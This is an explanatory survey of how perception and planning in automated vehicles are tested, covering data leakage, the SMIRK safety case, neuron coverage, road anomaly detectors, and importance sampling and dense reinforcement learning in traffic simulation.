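If test images are copies or near-copies of training images, the network can score well by remembering them, a problem known as data leakage. Driving data are especially prone to it because they come from video, in which consecutive frames look almost the same, and a random split puts neighboring frames in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found leakage in most visual datasets, and found that models memorize near-identical images as well as exact copies.

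Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much leaked test images raised a detector's score at Volvo Cars. They trained the detector on five drives and tested it on 1,790 images from two others. It scored 0.486 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well it found objects without false alarms. When they replaced 179 training images with copies of test images, the score rose to 0.595. If the detector had memorized those 179 images perfectly and improved on nothing else, the score would have reached only about 0.54, so the leaked images apparently also helped it with other images from the same drives. With all the test images leaked, the score was 0.835.

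They then split KITTI's labeled images in order, using the first 70 percent for training. They found 851 pairs of a training image and a test image with the same perceptual hash, a code that is similar for images that look similar. The Volvo split had no such pairs. This result applies to their own split of KITTI, but anyone who splits the dataset without checking which frames belong together risks the same overlap.

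Putting separate drives in the training and test sets doesn't always make the sets independent, because cars return to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined networks that draw a map of lane lines, road edges and crossings from sensor data. In the nuScenes dataset, about 80 percent of the validation samples and 85 percent of the test samples lay within 5 meters of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, the figures were 45 and 42 percent. On test streets away from the training streets, some methods lost more than 45 points out of 100. The original split was reasonable for testing the detection of cars and pedestrians, which change between visits, but not for testing the mapping of lane lines, which stay in place. Whether a test set is independent therefore depends on what the component has to do. A taxi company that drives only on streets it has already recorded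 might accept the score from the original split, but couldn't use it to justify entering a new neighborhood.

Industry engineers know about leakage, but they often catch it informally. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage, mostly after random splits. One had pooled images from several vehicles and divided them 70 to 30. Another became suspicious when a network did well on a type of scene that was rare in the team's data. Engineers compared images for similarity and checked GPS positions, but they also relied on noticing results that looked "too good to be true." Prevention depended more on experience than on formal policy. They said they had caught the industrial cases long before production, but they couldn't report cases they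 had missed, and a leak that raises a score from mediocre to good may not look suspicious.

### Requirements that nobody writes down

An auditor also needs to know what the dataset was supposed to contain. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people from 13 automotive companies and three research institutes, and found that written requirements often lag behind the software. For example, a team might extend a component from detecting pedestrians to predicting where they will walk. Everyone assumes the predictions must be accurate some number of seconds ahead, but nobody writes down the number. As a result, no test checks it, and nobody asks whether the training data show pedestrians for long enough. Similarly, a team might switch to a camera with a different range and resolution while the requirements, and perhaps the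 training images, still reflect the old one. The interviews explain how such gaps arise but can't show how common they are.

A written requirement for a dataset can be easy to check and nearly useless. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of requiring at least 10,000 labeled images. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labeled would fail, which is a sensible check for a broken labeling process, but 10,000 labeled images of empty freeway would pass. In another of their examples, the set must include pedestrians who are no more than 70 percent hidden, and the check rejects one who is 70.1 percent hidden. Someone stepping out from behind a van is almost completely hidden at first, so a dataset that followed this rule would leave out the moment when braking helps most.

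### SMIRK, a complete attempt

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it to publish a full safety argument for its learned component, which appears in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the component, preparing the data, training, verifying the trained network, and testing it inside the whole system. Each stage ends with an argument, and together the stages produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

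To complete all this, the team had to make the ODD very small. SMIRK operates on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, always upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed. There are no parked vans for a pedestrian to step out from behind. Pedestrians are partly hidden only when the edge of the image cuts them off, and in the final verification SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 22 percent of such images.

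The team wrote 20 requirements for the data. For instance, the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 meters, and no bounding box may be more than 10 percent larger than necessary. The simulator generated the labels, which removed most of the labeling problem. To keep the test independent, the team used different human figures for training, internal testing and final verification, and engineers from a separate company carried out the verification. The team also had to decide which population the data should represent. People under 20 make up 23 percent of Sweden's population and 27 percent of those in pedestrian accidents, but only 12 percent of those killed. The team chose human figures roughly in proportion to the deaths, with some extra women for fairness, so one figure in eight was a child.

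Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Their published results, however, reveal several problems that the overall verdict hides.

One requirement allows SMIRK to miss pedestrians in at most 7 percent of images within 50 meters. The network alone missed 0.18 percent. Adding SMIRK's check that rejects images unlike its training data raised the miss rate to 3.2 percent, still within the limit. But 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved a single figure, a male construction worker. He appears in about a third of the close images, and SMIRK missed him in roughly 8 percent of those, which is over the limit. SMIRK passed when the team looked separately at children, whom it considered the hardest group. The misses matter more because SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once.

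Another requirement changed between the specification and the results. The specification allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues compared the results with a limit of 3 percent. SMIRK's rate was 2.3 percent, which meets only the looser limit.

For the tests of the whole system, they reduced 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, angle and speed to 25 scenarios that were supposed to cover every pair of values. Twenty-five scenarios can't do that, because six figures and five walking angles alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The child moves straight toward the car in the image tests but never in these scenarios. The only figure who does so here is a woman who starts 20 meters ahead and runs. The car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 meters per second (36 miles per hour). The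 test still counted as a success, because the requirement was to start braking and SMIRK did. Hard braking over that distance should have removed much more speed, so an auditor would want to know when the brakes took hold.

Outsiders can find such problems because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, data and results in such detail, although their industrial partners were wary of putting their names to anything that might imply liability. The number of combinations to test would grow quickly for a real car. Five kinds of weather and three levels of light would raise it from 2,430 to 36,450, even before adding a second pedestrian or any traffic.

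The team also found that its training data was incomplete. The simulator contained only objects that someone had put there, so the network had little chance to learn which objects are not pedestrians. It could not tell people from simple geometric shapes until the team added images of cylinders to the training data. Real streets supply far more variety, but no developer can list everything that a network might mistake for a person.

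### After retraining

An audit applies to one version of a network. Developers retrain often, typically by collecting cases that the current version got wrong, labeling them and adding them to the training set. Because the same parameters help the network recognize both wheelchair users and cyclists, the new version can get better at recognizing wheelchair users but worse at recognizing cyclists, even if the training images of cyclists haven't changed.

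A new version of a pedestrian detector can have a better overall score than the old one and still miss more people in a particular group. Suppose the old version missed 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 150, having fixed 110 of the old misses and introduced 60 new ones. Suppose also that the test set includes 400 wheelchair users, and that the old version missed 10 of them while the new version misses those 10 and 40 more. The overall miss rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 percent, but the rate for wheelchair users has risen from 2.5 to 12.5 percent. To notice this, the developer has to compare the two versions case by case and have enough wheelchair users in the test set.

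Developers don't always treat such a loss as a reason to stop. A machine-learning engineer from Cruise told Saeeda and Abraham that the main requirement was that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important." Such a trade may be reasonable if it reduces total harm, but someone has to decide which road users bear the added risk, and an auditor should be able to find out who decided and why. The interviews also suggest that checks can fall behind retraining, so that developers deploy a new version with evidence gathered for an older one.

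Retraining also makes the test set less reliable over time. Once engineers add a failed test image to the training data, it can no longer serve as an independent test. If they choose among many versions of a model by their scores on the same images, they end up favoring versions that happen to suit those images. Re-splitting the data before each retraining is worse, because images used in earlier training end up in the test set. One verification engineer whom Babu and colleagues interviewed blamed constant re-splitting for leaving a team with no valid test data. Others recommended a fixed test set from entirely different places. Even a fixed set needs occasional additions as streets and vehicles change.

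### Less to inspect in an end-to-end network

Most of these audits rely on pedestrian labels. Abbaspour and colleagues list some end-to-end systems with no explicit perception task. Such a system can learn from recordings of human driving, with the driver's path as the label. This saves much of the cost of drawing boxes around objects, but an accurate recording can still be a bad training example, such as when the driver didn't notice a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk and drove on. A reviewer has to judge the driving to find such examples, which is slower and more open to dispute than judging whether a box fits.

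An auditor can still check such a dataset for leakage and for missing conditions, but has no object list to show whether a failure to brake came from poor detection, a wrong forecast or a bad plan, each of which would call for different training data. Developers can train the network to report pedestrians as an extra output, which gives the auditor something to measure, but the network may plan its path without using that output. Some newer systems also produce a written explanation of each decision. The network may not use the explanation to make the decision either, and somebody also has to check the example explanations used as training labels.

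## Experiments on finding corner cases before deployment

An audit can count only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Researchers look for others before deployment by altering images until a network makes a mistake, or by searching recorded driving for scenes unlike the training data.

### Five levels of corner case

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts camera corner cases into five levels. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to detect in theory.

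| Level | What is unusual | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the camera |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Object | A single thing | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar things | A storm has blown a tree onto the road |
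| Scenario | The way events unfold over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) extends the scheme to lidar and separates hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, from physical effects, such as dirt on the lens.

Whether a scene is a corner case also depends on the network. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) points out that a familiar object in an odd place causes trouble only if the network relies on location to recognize it. A person hidden behind a trailer is a different problem, because the image doesn't show them. The car has to know beforehand that, for example, children may appear between parked cars, and slow down before there is anything to detect.

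Some corner cases involve a rare object, like the bear. Others are rare combinations of common things, such as the person, bicycle and dark road in the Tempe crash. A search for strange objects might find the bear but would probably miss the combination.

### Altering images until the network makes a mistake

A computer can produce altered road images by the million, but nobody has labeled them with the right answer. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, got around this by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an image, at least one must be wrong. The method works as follows:

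1. Start with a road image on which all the networks agree, for example that the car should turn left.
2. Choose one network at random and calculate which small changes to the pixels would lower its confidence in that answer while keeping the others confident.
3. Favor changes that also activate a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) that no earlier test has activated.
4. Apply the changes within limits that keep the image plausible, such as darkening all of it equally or adding small black spots that resemble dirt on the lens.
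5. Repeat until the networks disagree, then save the image.

In mathematical terms, steps 2 and 3 climb the slope of

(sum of the other networks' confidence) − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence) + λ₂ × (output of the inactive neuron)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the three goals. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, three of which steered cars, at an average of about one per second on a laptop. In one case, slightly darkening an image made a network steer right, into a guardrail, when it should have turned left. However, the three steering networks were variants of one Nvidia design trained on the same data. They may well have shared some mistakes, and a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

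In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested one network at a time. They altered images that had recorded human steering angles, for example by adding rain, fog or blur. Fog doesn't change the road's shape, so the network should steer about as before. This is metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies how the answers to related inputs should compare and doesn't need a correct answer for every input. DeepTest reports an error when the squared difference between the network's angle on an altered image and the human angle exceeds a set multiple, λ, of the network's average squared error on the original images.

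In DeepTest, three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition made 6,339 errors with the error tolerance λ set to 5. The researchers reviewed the errors and judged 130 to be false positives. The total is a poor measure of the number of separate faults, because 4,112 came from a single network in fog. The total also depends on λ. For rain, DeepTest reported 6,133 errors at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. By the paper's figures, λ = 5 allowed one network to be off by about 14 degrees, although the steering angle never exceeded 25.

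After Tian and colleagues retrained one network on some of the altered images, its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10. But the fog came from photo-editing filters, and the networks controlled only steering, so these experiments couldn't test whether a car would brake for a pedestrian.

### Neuron coverage

Both tools tried to raise neuron coverage, a measure borrowed from ordinary software testing. Programmers often check what share of a program's lines their tests have run, because a line that has never run may hide a bug. That doesn't work for a neural network, which runs nearly all its code on any input. Pei and colleagues therefore counted neurons:

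neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends on the chosen threshold that a neuron's output must exceed to count as activated. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a network of six neurons, where the same input produces 67 percent coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at 0.75.

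*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can activate almost every neuron in a network, and that errors remain even after tests have activated every neuron. A network's output depends on how strongly many neurons respond together, so activating each one once leaves most of the network's behavior untested.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most thorough test of neuron coverage. They modified two standard methods for generating misleading images to raise coverage as well, then built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two that steer cars. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of testing, though they don't call it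 useless.

DeepXplore and DeepTest did find real errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that they succeeded because they deliberately searched for misleading images, not because of coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) supports this explanation. In its replication, methods driven by coverage found fewer defects than methods that simply follow the network's gradients.

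Newer coverage measures have problems too. Neural Coverage, for example, drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 percent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

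### Searching recordings for unfamiliar objects

Altered images start from scenes already recorded. To find new scenes, a developer can run a detector over the fleet's recordings and pick out whatever looks unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, or anomaly segmentation when the detector marks the unfamiliar pixels.

The simplest version uses the perception network's uncertainty. For each pixel, the network gives a probability for every class it was trained to recognize, such as road, car or person. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest probability. A patch of ordinary road might get 0.99 for "road", which gives a score of 0.01. On the bear, the highest probability might be 0.3 for "person", which gives a score of 0.7. The method fails if the network gives a high probability to the wrong class, such as 0.98 for "person" on the bear.

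*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) adds a second stage. The detector marks every image patch that scores above 0.1, and a small extra part of the network processes only those patches and outlines the obstacles. Earlier detectors had often learned to detect strange textures and could miss a traffic cone in the lane. To address this, Mu, Chen and Xu trained their detector on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved familiar roadside objects onto the road.

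The table compares LARAD with PixOOD, another recent detector, using the scores that Mu and colleagues list. Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector separates anomalous pixels from normal ones, and 100 is perfect. FPR95 is the percentage of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of anomalous pixels.

| Benchmark | LARAD: AP | LARAD: FPR95 | PixOOD: AP | PixOOD: FPR95 |
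|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 96.59 | 2.51 | 68.88 | 54.33 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 90.61 | 0.07 | 88.90 | 0.30 |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.13 | 3.96 | 96.39 | 4.30 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 77.81 | 11.58 | 93.55 | 0.54 |

These scores are high, but neither detector does well on every benchmark. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found, which contains many very small obstacles, yet on the first benchmark it would have to flag more than half of the normal pixels to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weakness on Lost & Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to small, isolated objects.

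Other recent detectors use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can compare part of an image with a phrase. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points in precision over Mask2Anomaly, an earlier detector, on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that needs no retraining and reaches an AP of 75.01 on Lost & Found, using text prompts for unfamiliar objects. The paper calls this the highest score of all methods, but LARAD and PixOOD score higher in the table. Mu and colleagues argue that vision-language models have no explicit way to judge whether an object belongs where it is. For example, a model may recognize a traffic cone but not detect that it is in the wrong place.

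False alarms are common in unfamiliar scenery. LARAD flagged a horse-drawn carriage, which might merit review, but it also flagged distant mountains. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) shows that detectors trained on German roads produce many false alarms on Indian roads, and more at night.

### Measuring what a planner has practiced

A planner can be out of its depth on a road with nothing strange on it. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tried to predict this from the planner's training data. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following another vehicle, and counted how often the same combination occurred in training. Their measure is

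competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage rises from 0 to 1 as the number of examples in the training data approaches a chosen target. Complexity also ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of things in the scene, the obstacles and the traffic nearby. If the target is 2,000 examples and the training data has 500, coverage is 0.25. With a complexity of 0.4, competence is 0.15.

In one experiment, a planner trained on driving in Singapore was tested in Boston. Its errors were smaller where its competence was higher, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, so competence accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variation in the errors. One reason is that a scene can be easy even if the planner hasn't practiced it. In one low-competence example, the planner correctly stayed stopped behind the vehicle ahead. Another likely reason is that the nine patterns used to measure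 competence leave out too much. None of them records that traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so a Boston intersection can count as well practiced because of Singapore examples.

### About 10,500 false alarms for each find

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Suppose one recorded frame in a million contains a corner case, and the detector flags 95 percent of such frames and 1 percent of ordinary ones. In a million frames, it will flag an average of 0.95 corner cases and 10,000 ordinary frames, or about 10,500 false alarms for each corner case it finds.

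If a reviewer needs five seconds per alarm, finding one corner case takes nearly 15 hours of work. A fleet of 100 cars, each recording ten frames a second around the clock, would produce about 315 million alarms a year, which would take about 220 full-time reviewers to check. The reviewers would probably miss some of the corner cases that the detector had caught, because they would have to stay alert through thousands of ordinary frames in a row.

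Raising the detector's recall from 95 to 100 percent would barely help, leaving 10,000 false alarms per find. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 105 per find. A second detector that checks the first one's alarms could do nearly as well if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but two detectors trained on the same German streets may both raise false alarms about mountains. Grouping neighboring frames into clips saves work but doesn't improve the ratio of false alarms to finds if false alarms last as long as real events.

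This example assumes that 1 percent of ordinary frames are flagged, but the benchmarks measure the percentage of pixels. LARAD's 2.51 percent would be about 50,000 pixels in a two-megapixel image, so the share of ordinary frames with at least one flagged patch could be much higher than 1 percent.

The problem is worse in a moving car because nobody has time to review the alarms. At ten frames a second, a 1 percent false-alarm rate means an alarm about every ten seconds, and a taxi can't brake for each one. Uber programmed its one-second delay to avoid this kind of unnecessary braking.

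### Estimating the cases that nobody has found

A benchmark can include only the anomalies that someone thought to collect. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark built from three existing datasets, acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which anomalies a car will meet, but it lets developers train on artificial ones made from a large collection of everyday photographs. Training on artificial anomalies does raise scores; LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 89.38 to 94.13 as Mu and colleagues added two more sets. LARAD may have become better at recognizing whatever doesn't belong on a road, or the new training anomalies may just resemble those in the benchmark. PixOOD's results show that a detector can excel on one collection and do badly on another.

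The collections are also small. RoadAnomaly has 60 images from the web, according to *Mask2Anomaly* (2023). *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, 2021) offers 100 test images of anomalies and 327 of obstacles, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists 1,000 hidden test images for Fishyscapes. A detector that caught the anomaly in all 60 RoadAnomaly images could still miss up to about 5 percent of anomalies in similar images, at 95 percent confidence, and its miss rate on dissimilar images would be unknown.

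One reply is that a developer can estimate how much remains unseen without imagining any of it. If a search keeps turning up new kinds of corner case, many more probably remain. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts a number on this:

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ kinds found exactly once / total finds

Koopman's two imaginary cars are a good test of the method. Each had about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The car with 100 kinds of hazard met each kind about ten times and almost none just once, so the estimate is close to zero. The car with 100,000 kinds met about 990 of them exactly once, so the estimate is 99 percent. The method correctly distinguishes the two cars even though they had the same number of surprises, and it does so without a list of the missing hazards.

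The estimate works so well here because every surprise gets counted and the kinds are clearly distinct. In a real search, a kind of corner case that the detector never flags is never counted, so the estimate may fall to zero even though the car keeps encountering that kind. Checking for such gaps by hand is hardly practical. In the example above, the detector misses one corner case in every 20 million frames, so a reviewer who spent five seconds on each frame would need about 14 working years to find one.

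The estimate also depends on how engineers classify the corner cases they find. If they treat a person carrying a mattress and a person carrying a door as different kinds, nearly every case they find may be new. If they classify both as "pedestrian with a large object," the search may look almost complete. The estimate holds only for driving like that in the recordings, so a developer would have to start again in a new city.

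Comparing two sources can reveal some of what a single detector misses. Suppose an image detector finds 40 corner cases in a set of recordings, a search for moments when test drivers braked hard finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The braking search found half of the detector's cases. If it finds half of all cases, the total is 100, of which 30 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent. If both tend to pick up the same obvious cases, the estimate is too low. With 35 cases in common, it would be 57. Hard braking is probably a better second source than another image detector, because it doesn't depend on how unfamiliar the image looks. But both sources would miss a hazard that the detector classed as ordinary and the driver didn't notice.

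## Simulated driving and the search for rare failures

In a simulator, a developer can have a pedestrian step out from behind a van into the car's path as many times as needed, shifting the timing by a tenth of a second each time, without hurting anyone.

Developers use simulators to find failures so that engineers can fix them, and to estimate how often the car will fail on the road. People often confuse these two purposes. A search for failures works best when the simulated traffic is as dangerous as possible, but the share of runs that end in a crash then depends on how intensively developers searched, and does not show how often the car would crash on the road.

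*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) uses a search for failures to estimate how likely they are. It tests a simple collision avoidance system at a simulated crosswalk with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns to favor those that earn a reward. The software controlled the pedestrian and earned a reward when the car came closer than a set safe distance. The method divides the number of runs without a failure by the total number of runs, and treats the result as the probability that the system meets its safety specification. But the pedestrian gets better at provoking failures during training, so training for longer would lower this figure even if the car stayed the same. The pedestrian could also move at up to 10 meters per second, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter,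 and the calculation doesn't correct for how rarely people move that fast.

### Importance sampling

The missing correction has a standard form. A scenario has many possible versions, x, which differ in how fast the pedestrian walks, when she steps out and so on. On real roads, version x comes up with probability f(x). Let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that version and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability per scenario is then

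p = Σ f(x) × I(x)

added up over all versions. Plain simulation draws versions from f and counts the share that crash. After n runs, the relative standard error (the typical chance error, as a fraction of the answer) is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

If the probability p of a crash in a simulated run is one in a million, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 million runs. Only about 100 of them end in a crash, so the computer spends nearly all its time simulating drives without one.

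Importance sampling draws the versions from a riskier distribution, g, in which dangerous ones come up more often. Multiplying and dividing by g leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ g(x) × I(x) × f(x)/g(x)

The tester can therefore draw from g, as long as each crash counts as f/g instead of 1. If the pedestrian steps out at the worst moment 1,000 times as often under g as on the road, each of those crashes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

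If g raises the crash probability to one in ten and all crashes have the same weight, that weight is 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The relative standard error becomes √(0.9 / (0.1 × n)), which reaches 10 percent at 900 runs instead of 100 million. About 90 of those 900 runs crash, so the estimated crash probability is still 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million.

The best sampling distribution g would produce only crashes, each with a weight equal to the crash probability p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Choosing it requires already knowing p, so testers have to approach it in steps. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, did this for a system that brakes when another car cuts in. They used 403,581 lane changes, recorded by 98 cars over three years, to model how people cut in. They started with an event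 less rare than a crash, such as a very small gap between the cars, and shifted the distribution toward the cut-ins that produced it. They then tightened the definition of the event and repeated the process until only crashes counted.

They estimated 7.4 crashes per ten million lane changes. Getting within 20 percent of the answer at 80 percent confidence took 7,840 runs, compared with 55 million by plain simulation, and they report a 7,000-fold gain. Finding g took another 24,000 runs, which reduces the gain to about 1,700-fold.

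### How a bad choice of g hides failures

In the 900-run example, g made every kind of crash more common. Suppose instead that half of the car's crash probability comes from pedestrians behind vans and half from drivers who run red lights, and that the tester has thought only of the vans. Under g, van crashes happen in one run in ten and red-light crashes in one run in a million. In 900 runs the tester sees about 90 van crashes, each with a weight of 0.000005, and almost certainly no red-light crash. The estimate is one in two million, half the true value. The calculated standard error is still about 10 percent, so the tester can't detect the mistake from the results.

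This estimate is statistically unbiased, because its average over many repeated test campaigns is correct. But about 999 campaigns in 1,000 would underestimate the risk by half. The remaining one would include a single red-light crash with a weight of 0.5, which would make its estimated crash probability more than 500 times too high.

If g never produces drivers who run red lights, even the average is wrong. Huang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. When a batch of runs contained no crashes in one part of the distribution, their procedure would have set that part's share to zero and never sampled it again. They recommend keeping every part's share above a minimum, such as 1 percent.

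Testers also must choose the first g before they know how the car fails, so they often design it around simplified stand-ins for the car, called surrogate models. The car under test may fail in situations where the surrogates don't. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a way to learn where the car and the surrogates differ most in safety and to adjust the test traffic to match.

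### What each added condition costs

Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the general rule that evaluating a function of d variables on a grid, to within an error of ε, takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations. With ten values per variable, a cut-in described by three variables has 1,000 combinations. Adding road friction makes 10,000, and ten variables give 10 billion. At one second per run, a single computer would need about 317 years to test all 10 billion.

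Random sampling does not need the grid, because the number of plain runs needed depends on the crash probability and not on the number of variables. Importance sampling loses part of this advantage. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for every choice the other road users make, so small mismatches between f and g multiply.

For example, suppose each choice contributes a factor of 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance. The factor averages 1, as it should, but its square averages 1.25, so the variance of the product after d choices is 1.25^d − 1. That is about 8 after ten choices and almost 5 billion after 100. If the other drivers choose ten times a second, 100 choices take ten seconds. Liu and Feng write that this growth in variance is why most tests based on importance sampling handle only short scenes with few other road users.

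One solution is to let the surrounding traffic behave naturally nearly all the time and change it only at the few moments that could lead to a crash. At all other moments g equals f, so the factor is 1 and the variance doesn't grow. The tester then has to find the dangerous moments and decide which vehicles to change and how.

### Dense reinforcement learning

A neural network can learn to make these decisions, but only if its training overcomes what Liu and Feng (2024) call the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Driving involves so many variables, and safety-critical events are so rare, that most driving data contain almost no information about these events, and collecting more data mostly adds uneventful driving.

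After each batch of simulated driving, the training software adjusts the network in the direction that the batch favors on average. If one moment in a million is critical, the other 999,999 add only noise to that average. Liu and Feng prove that counting the uneventful moments as zero leaves the average unchanged, provided that their true contribution averages zero. If the noise is also about as large in critical moments as in uneventful ones, the variance falls by a factor of at least 10^r, where r is the rarity of critical moments (6 for one in a million). They argue that this second condition roughly holds at the start of training, when the network's settings are still random.

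Dense reinforcement learning applies this idea by training only on the critical moments, so that the remaining data are dense with information. Feng and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2023. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how they tested it with a real car on two closed tracks, the urban Mcity track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti. The car reacted to virtual vehicles as if they were really around it, and these vehicles occasionally made the dangerous maneuvers that the network had learned.

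According to Michigan Engineering, this reduced the test miles by 99.99 percent, a 10,000-fold speed-up, although the article's headline gives a factor of 1,000. The speed-up depends on the test, and *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

### A crash rate for an open-source car

TeraSim, the same university's open-source traffic simulator, lets other testers use these methods. Its designers define each kind of dangerous behavior by a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, when a driver is within 20 meters of a vehicle moving at least 5 meters per second slower, TeraSim may make that driver fail to brake in time.

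In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues used TeraSim to test Autoware, an open-source Level 4 driving system, on a virtual copy of Mcity. They first checked the simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. TeraSim's designers can tune the probabilities of dangerous behavior to match such records, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be.

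The table compares their results with the earlier ones from Sun and colleagues.

| | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |
| Autoware crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Autoware compared with humans | about 2,000 times worse | about 1,000 times worse |

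Autoware's disadvantage halved between the two papers, mostly because the human benchmark was higher and partly because the estimate for Autoware was lower.

These results are also an easy test of the method. A car that crashes every 330 miles would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of plain simulation, which is enough for a 10 percent standard error. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles to produce as many. The acceleration matters for cars this safe, and a poorly chosen g could cause the most harm there because the tester would have few crashes from plain simulation to compare with the estimate.

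Both teams ran the tests on several rented cloud machines with 36 processor cores each. If 936 hours is the total across machines, the tests used about 34,000 core-hours, or 16 minutes of machine time for each of the 3,500 runs. If several machines ran in parallel for 936 hours, the total was higher. Either way, computing costs little compared with a test fleet. The larger investment is in the engineering, including recording years of traffic and building a model of human driving from it.

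The teams also reduced the computation needed by not simulating sensors. They gave Autoware the exact position of every object around it, so the crash rates exclude crashes caused by failing to detect a pedestrian. An end-to-end car doesn't take a list of objects as input, so it needs simulated camera images or other sensor data. *TeraSim-World* (2025) extends the platform to create safety-critical data for such systems.

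The tests also found faults that engineers could act on. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around a car that was edging in, then got stuck. This happened only at certain relative positions of the two cars, so a fixed scenario could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

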